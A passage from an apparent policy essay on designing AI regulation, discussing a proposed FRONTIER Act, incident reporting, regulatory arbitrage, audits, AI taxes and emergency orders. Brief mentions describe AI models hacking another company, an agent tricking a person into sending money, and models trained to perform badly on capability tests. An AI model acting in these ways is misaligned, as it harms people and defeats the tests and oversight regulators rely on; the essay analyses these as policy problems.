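The law has cut incidents by a quarter, but the number recorded has almost tripled. Use of AI is growing quickly, so researchers would need to compare incidents with use. If use had doubled between the two years, the rate of actual incidents would have fallen by more than 60 percent.

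The FRONTIER Act would help only a little. From 2028 the Commerce Department would send Congress and the President a yearly report that combined and anonymized the incidents it had reviewed. Even if Congress released these reports, outside researchers could not compare developers just above a threshold with those just below it, as economists did with banks to learn what they would pay to avoid Dodd-Frank. Reporting would also begin only after the law passed, so there would be no equivalent figures for earlier years.

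The bill does provide a partial check, because the public could report incidents too. If the public reported 20 incidents in a year, and companies had separately reported 15 of those, companies would seem to report about three quarters of all incidents. If companies had filed 27 reports in total, the true number of incidents would be about 36. This estimate works only if the incidents that outsiders notice are typical, but many of the most worrying failures happen inside a company, where no outsider would see them.

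The benefit of preventing rare catastrophes is the hardest to measure. Suppose a law halves the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. On average, that prevents $500 million in damage a year, more than the total cost of higher prices in the example. But the chance of going ten years without such a disaster would be about 90 percent without the law and 95 percent with it. Either way, the most likely outcome is ten years without a disaster, during which people would see the higher prices but not the benefit.

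## Designing AI rules that are harder to exploit

A government can regulate only the companies it can reach, and AI developers operate in many countries. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue in *AI regulation* (2025) that this forces a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. If governments tolerate differences between their rules, companies can exploit those differences. If each government insists on its own rules, companies may need a separate version of a product for every market.

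When countries have different AI rules, companies face a separate fixed cost of compliance in each one. If complying costs $300,000 a year per country regardless of sales, a company operating in ten countries with different rules would pay $3 million. That is 0.15 percent of revenue for a company with $2 billion in sales, and the entire revenue of a startup with $3 million. Larger companies can probably also exploit differences between countries' rules more easily, since a startup with one office can't easily move part of its work abroad.

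Lancieri and his co-authors describe regulation as a game with several steps. A government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, the government enforces the rules more strictly or tolerates the evasion, and some companies leave. Google and Meta left China rather than obey its censorship laws. Apple, by contrast, moved its chargers to USB-C worldwide after the EU required it. Competition authorities aligned their merger reviews more closely through international bodies because a single country could block a global merger, but rivalry over industrial policy is now making those reviews diverge. Lancieri and colleagues also say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator, preventing enforcement of the GDPR. Weak enforcement alone would not prove capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, which also requires intentional action by the industry.

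They expect AI regulation to end in "strategic fragmentation", with countries going their own way in areas such as computing and training data and cooperating where it benefits them. Fragmentation and arbitrage can also feed each other. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* points out that conflicting rules make arbitrage possible, because a company can work from a permissive country and reach a strict one through intermediaries.

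The EU faces the same trade-off among its member states, which are setting up the AI Act's supervised sandboxes. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies apply to whichever country is easiest. The Commission can issue rules that give participation the same legal effect throughout the EU. Such rules would spare startups from repeating the process in 27 countries, but they would also make the most lenient sandbox more valuable, so mutual recognition needs a common minimum standard.

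Companies also use arbitrage as an argument against having rules at all. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that regulation would drive AI development to countries with minimal oversight. The paper disputes this and calls the supposed "wild west" of Chinese AI development largely a myth. The threat is also weaker against laws like the EU AI Act, which apply based on where a company sells. A company can't escape such a law by moving its office, and it loses customers if it leaves the market.

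### Rules that follow their purpose

Legislators can state a rule's purpose and add an anti-avoidance clause, which lets an official or a court disregard an arrangement that a company made mainly to escape the rule. This counters the advantage of companies that can afford to reorganize around a definition. Dodd-Frank's derivatives rules would have been harder for American banks to escape if the regulator had asked whether a foreign subsidiary's losses would end up with the parent, instead of whether the parent had signed a guarantee. The FRONTIER Act applies the idea narrowly by adding the stages of training together, while the early New York bill applied it to a developer's whole corporate structure.

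Several countries have clauses like this in their tax laws, but no court has yet applied one to an AI developer. Because the clause depends on motive, a large company can protect itself by having its lawyers record a business reason for each step before taking it. A startup that splits in two because its founders have quarreled may have no such record and look guilty. Officials could reduce this risk by ruling on proposed arrangements in advance, free of charge.

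Legislators can also search a draft for loopholes before they vote. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) does something similar for the EU AI Act by classifying types of "avoision", conduct that falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion.

### Triggers tied to what a model can do

A developer can stay below a computing threshold by training more efficiently or by distilling another company's model. A capability trigger would cover any model that can, for example, break into well-defended computer networks, however it was trained. Developers could no longer avoid the heavier duties by counting training operations in a favorable way, and large but harmless models would not face those duties.

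A capability trigger, under which duties begin when a test finds a dangerous ability, gives developers a reason to test rarely, use weak tests, or train the model to do badly on them. The FRONTIER Act would leave developers some discretion, since large ones would identify their own risk thresholds in their safety frameworks, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department.

A two-step trigger would be harder to exploit. Crossing a computing threshold would only oblige a developer to submit the model for a government test, and the result would determine the developer's other duties. Legislators could then set the threshold low enough to include efficient models, because crossing it would put little burden on developers of harmless models. Testing 50 models a year at $200,000 each would cost the government $10 million annually. The tests would have to be reliable, though, and nobody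 has solved that problem.

Dropping numbers altogether makes rules less predictable. The EU's Digital Markets Act places special duties on large platforms it calls gatekeepers. CSIS's *Brussels vs. Brussels* reports that because the European Commission is willing to abandon its numerical process for choosing gatekeepers, every cloud provider is unsure whether it will be next. A company the Commission selects has at most six months to comply.

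### Duties that rise gradually

When a duty takes full effect at a size threshold, some companies stop growing just below it, as American banks did after Dodd-Frank. Legislators can remove most of this incentive by increasing the duty gradually as companies grow.

Let the cost of the duty rise steadily from zero at the threshold to its full amount K over the next W dollars of revenue. Each extra dollar of revenue then brings in a profit of m and adds K/W to the cost, so growth always pays if

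K/W < m, or W > K/m

In the earlier example, the duties cost $5 million a year once revenue passed $500 million, and a company made 10 cents of profit on each extra dollar. The phase-in therefore has to cover more than $50 million of revenue. If it runs from $500 million to $600 million, a growing company keeps 5 of every 10 cents of profit it makes in that range.

The banks' behavior is fairly good evidence for this option, but a phase-in is harder to apply to audits because an audit is hard to divide into parts. A law could require audits every three years at first, then every two, then every year, or the government could refund a shrinking share of the audit bill. Some companies would still limit their growth a little, because a phase-in works like a small tax on growth across a wider range. It also doesn't help a newcomer whose first model puts it in the top tier.

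### The same answers for everyone

Much of what startups spend on compliance goes to working out what a rule means. Officials can do that work once by publishing a completed example of a safety plan, a standard audit contract and a short incident form. If 200 startups would each have paid a lawyer $50,000 for these documents, the government would save them $10 million by spending $1 million to write a free set.

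How a regulator answers questions matters at least as much, because a company that can call the regulator gets a head start. This was a serious problem with the unpublished American framework of 2026. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. A regulator can remove the advantage by answering in writing and publishing each answer to everyone on the same day, without naming the company that asked.

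The FRONTIER Act would do part of this. The Commerce Department would have to invite public comment on its regulations, and it would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year of enactment, which leaves them about six months to respond to the final requirements. If the department finished late, they would have less time, which would favor developers that already have frameworks. The published frameworks could also serve as free examples for smaller companies, although developers may black out trade secrets.

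Companies could game this system by choosing their questions. The first company to ask describes the facts, so the answer may fit its product better than anyone else's. Others may not ask, to avoid revealing a product. Templates also encourage some companies to copy the example, change the name and do nothing more.

Officials could go further and publish the checkable parts of a rule as software, with sample cases that show what passes. Automated compliance saves the slower company the most time if both companies can get it, and a free official version would ensure that they can. The FRONTIER Act takes only a small step in this direction, requiring developers to supply some information about their models in a machine-readable format. Software can test whether a report arrived within 72 hours but not whether a safeguard was reasonable. Once officials publish the test, companies will also do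 only what is needed to pass it, and whoever first finds an error in the code can use it as a loophole.

### Auditors that the developer does not choose

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse because, it argues, safety claims about AI still rely entirely on developers' own tests or on testers the developers selected. If the government assigned the auditors, developers could no longer choose them.

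Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, give a theoretical reason to expect large effects from independent checks. In their model, an AI supplier decides how open its system is to inspection and how much safety work to do. A customer buys the system only if it is open enough to meet a required minimum, then decides how closely to watch it. The customer watches less if switching to another supplier would be expensive, because finding a fault is then of little use. The supplier pays a penalty only if someone can prove that harm occurred. It therefore meets the visible minimum and stops there, and the amount of safety work it does, e, is

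e = (penalty / k) × (H + Δ)

Here k measures how quickly safety work becomes more expensive, H is the exposure from the supplier's own openness and the customer's monitoring, and Δ is the extra exposure from independent audits. Burnat and Davidson call it proxy compliance when the supplier meets the minimum but does less safety work than would be best for society. In their numerical example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the supplier does no safety work.

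| Setting | Safety work (e) | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is expensive, no independent audit | 0.23 | 37% |
| Switching is cheaper, no independent audit | 0.33 | 27% |
| Switching is cheaper, strong independent audit | 0.60 | 0% |

By the same formula, an audit this strong would reduce the chance of harm to zero even if switching stayed expensive, because the example sets Δ at 1, which means the audit alone exposes the supplier to the full penalty whenever harm occurs. Real auditors miss things, so the last row is an upper limit. Cheaper switching has the separate benefit of letting customers move to small suppliers as well as away from careless ones.

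A developer can hinder an assigned auditor by limiting what it sees. The FRONTIER Act would let large developers bar their yearly auditors from taking notes or copying documents and require them to read sensitive material on site. But the very largest developers could impose only reasonable, narrowly tailored restrictions on their licensed auditors, who would have to describe any serious limits in their reports.

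*Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes instead that governments license private regulators that compete for clients. It warns that competition may fail if there is too little work to support several regulators, if changing regulators costs too much, or if the regulators collude. The first problem seems likely, since there are about five frontier laboratories to supervise. The paper suggests possible limits on regulators' market share, which a government could apply directly if it assigned the work.

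### Money for people who can't afford to take part

Companies that can spare engineers to sit on technical standards committees have more influence over the standards, so governments could pay small firms and public-interest groups to take part. If an engineer's time and travel cost $150,000 a year, ten funded seats would cost $1.5 million a year.

The evidence that paying for expertise would help is indirect. Carpenter and colleagues' work on the Dodd-Frank comments suggests that it would, but they did not study a program that paid for it.

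Large companies could capture a fund's money through groups they finance, so the fund would need to ask applicants who pays them. Officials might also prefer groups that agree with them. Drawing names at random from qualified applicants would reduce that danger, though it might leave out the best experts.

Funding also doesn't help people who never learn of a meeting. If the Commerce Department published its contacts with outsiders, as the Dodd-Frank agencies did, small developers could at least see whom its officials were meeting and ask for equal time.

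### Review on a schedule

A scheduled review can correct a rushed law, update an outdated threshold, or remove an exemption that mostly protects established products. Romano favored such reviews, but if Coffee's theory is right, the public will have stopped paying attention by the time they happen.

What happens by default matters most in a review, as it did when Congress changed what happened if the FDA did nothing. If a law expires unless legislators renew it, its opponents only need to delay renewal. If it continues unless legislators change it, delay benefits its supporters and any companies the law accidentally protects. One compromise is to keep the law in force but require an outside body to publish evidence on costs, market entry and accidents before each review, so that small groups do not have to collect it themselves.

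Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review its rules on safety frameworks every year. It could make those rules stricter or looser, but it could only raise the thresholds. The bill schedules no review of its limits on state laws.

Legislators could also require a review after a serious accident instead of on a set date. Kelley reported that Representative Subramanyam requested new language on containing models after OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A review after an accident would happen while the public was paying attention, which would address Coffee's worry. It would also bring back the haste that worried Romano, so it might work best with a fixed period for gathering evidence, perhaps 90 days.

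### A tax in place of some duties

A government could tax AI companies in proportion to their revenue and pay for their audits itself, instead of making each company buy its own.

The four chatbot companies in the earlier example have revenues of $2 million, $20 million, $200 million and $2 billion. If each buys a $400,000 audit and compliance service, they spend $1.6 million in total, and the smallest spends 20 percent of its revenue. A 0.072 percent tax on their combined revenue of $2.222 billion raises the same amount, but the smallest company pays $1,440 and the largest $1.44 million.

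Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a tax on AI can discourage harmful activity, compensate people harmed by it, and pay for regulators. They also argue that taxes are easier for small firms than new compliance systems, because companies already know how to file and pay taxes and governments already know how to collect them. In the United States, Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills can need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate.

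They present taxes as a complement to other rules, not a replacement, which seems right. A tax can replace the payment for an audit but not the audit itself, because a tax return doesn't show whether a model is safe. They also think taxes are poorly suited to some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

Companies can avoid taxes on AI by relabeling revenue, because it is hard to say which products count as AI, or by moving computing to a country with a lower rate. They may also pass the tax on to customers. The choice of what to tax can restore the advantage of large firms. Suppose the government puts a 1 percent tax on computing spending instead of revenue. A startup that spends $500 million on computing and has $10 million in sales would owe $5 million, half its revenue. A laboratory that spends $10 billion and has $20 billion in sales would owe $100 million, or 0.5 percent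 of its revenue.

### Emergency orders

Sometimes officials have to act before they can write a rule, and the sudden export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how much this can hurt a company. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

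The power would come with a procedure:

1. The Secretary warns the developer and gives it a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time, the Secretary has to explain why in writing.
2. A provisional order takes effect. It states its preliminary basis, what the developer must stop doing and what would end the order. Congress receives a copy within three days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide the matter. The Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that the evidence supports it.
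4. The provisional order ends after 45 days at the latest. To continue, the Secretary must issue a final order with written factual findings and publish it.
5. The final order ends after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.
6. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which has to set a schedule within 10 days.

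This procedure would address several of the complaints about the summer. If a competitor's warning prompted an order, as Amazon's warning about Fable apparently did, the developer would see the information the Secretary relied on. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to stop an order that didn't follow the procedure.

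The protection is weakest in the first 45 days. Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, unless the developer claimed that the law was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a court might never examine it. A startup that earns $1 million a week from its only model would lose about $6.4 million in 45 days, while a laboratory with five models could keep selling the other four. The Secretary would not have to publish provisional orders, so customers might not learn why a product they depended on had disappeared.

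The renewals have no limit, so a suspension could last for years, although each renewal would require fresh findings and allow a court challenge. The government could also avoid the procedure by giving another reason for its actions. The clause covers actions that officials take "in whole or in substantial part" because of imminent catastrophic risk, so an administration might say that its export controls protect an ordinary trade or security interest. A quiet request from officials to a developer might also escape review in practice, because a developer that wants to stay on good terms with them is unlikely to sue.

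Opponents of emergency powers may think the Secretary has too much discretion, since the hearing officer would work for the person who signed the order. Others may think the test is too strict, because officials would have to wait until a danger of mass casualties was present or impending. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a rival bipartisan bill with an easier test to meet, under which the Department of Homeland Security could shut down systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm. Congress would have to reconcile the two bills if it wanted both, because the FRONTIER Act says no other law authorizes such restrictions unless it expressly refers to the Act's procedure.

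### Precise rules and broad standards

A precise rule, such as "45 days", is easy to follow because any employee can check whether it applies, but it is also easy to evade because everyone can see what it doesn't cover. A broad standard, such as "imminent", leaves fewer gaps, but its meaning depends on what officials and judges later decide, and companies with good lawyers are best at predicting and influencing those decisions.

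A rule on reporting incidents can be precise or broad. A precise version would require a developer to file a two-page form within 72 hours if a model it is running enters another organization's computer system without permission, or if an outsider copies the model's parameters. A broad version would require a developer to promptly report any incident that a reasonable developer would consider a serious threat to the public.

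Suppose the precise list and the broad version each apply to a 40-person developer with $10 million in yearly revenue and a leading laboratory with $20 billion. All figures are illustrative. The small developer has 10 suspicious events a year and the laboratory has 2,000. Checking an event against the precise list takes two hours of staff time, worth $200. Training staff to use the list costs the small developer $20,000 a year and the laboratory $200,000. Under the broad version, the small developer pays a law firm $60,000 a year to maintain its policy and $5,000 for advice on each event. The laboratory uses its own lawyers, who cost $400,000 a year for the policy and $1,000 for each event.

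| Illustrative figures | Small developer, precise rule | Small developer, broad standard | Laboratory, precise rule | Laboratory, broad standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $22,000 | $110,000 | $600,000 | $2.4 million |
| Share of revenue | 0.22% | 1.1% | 0.003% | 0.012% |
| Time from discovery to report | 3 days | 14 days | 3 days | 7 days |
| Reports per 100 serious incidents | 70 | 90 | 50 | 60 |

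The precise list omits 30 of every 100 serious incidents, such as an agent that tricks a person into sending money but never enters a computer system. The laboratory keeps another 20 off the list by paying a contractor to run its riskiest tests, so that the laboratory is not running the model. The small developer has no reason to do this. Under the broad standard, the small developer misjudges 10 incidents, while the laboratory's lawyers write careful memos arguing that 40 were not serious.

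In this example, the broad standard produces more reports from both companies, but it raises the small developer's cost fivefold and makes its reports much slower. It also gives the laboratory an advantage because it has lawyers. If the reports were public, a customer comparing them might conclude that the small developer was more dangerous because it disclosed a larger share of its incidents.

The FRONTIER Act mixes the two approaches. Its 72-hour deadline is precise, but the clock starts only when a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer could gain time by investigating slowly. Germer has called for requiring companies to make records at the time, which would help show when the clock should have started. The bill's list of incidents includes unauthorized access to a model's parameters, which is fairly clear, and "loss of control",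 which it doesn't define. The maximum penalty for one day's violation is $1 million, which is 10 percent of the small developer's yearly revenue and 0.005 percent of the laboratory's.

A better rule might combine the short list for clear cases with a general duty to report anything comparably dangerous, and give companies a free official answer within a day when they are unsure. If the list settled eight of the small developer's ten events and officials answered its questions about the other two, its yearly cost would stay close to $22,000. The laboratory would have to defend its use of contractors under the general duty. This approach would need enough officials to answer companies' questions, and someone would have to tell them about the contractors.

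The person who reports a laboratory's evasions would most likely be an employee. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including a developer's staff, report an incident confidentially. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June draft that preceded the bill, had a section protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, but the July bill has none. Restoring it would cost a 40-person developer almost nothing and would make the laboratory's evasions much harder to hide.
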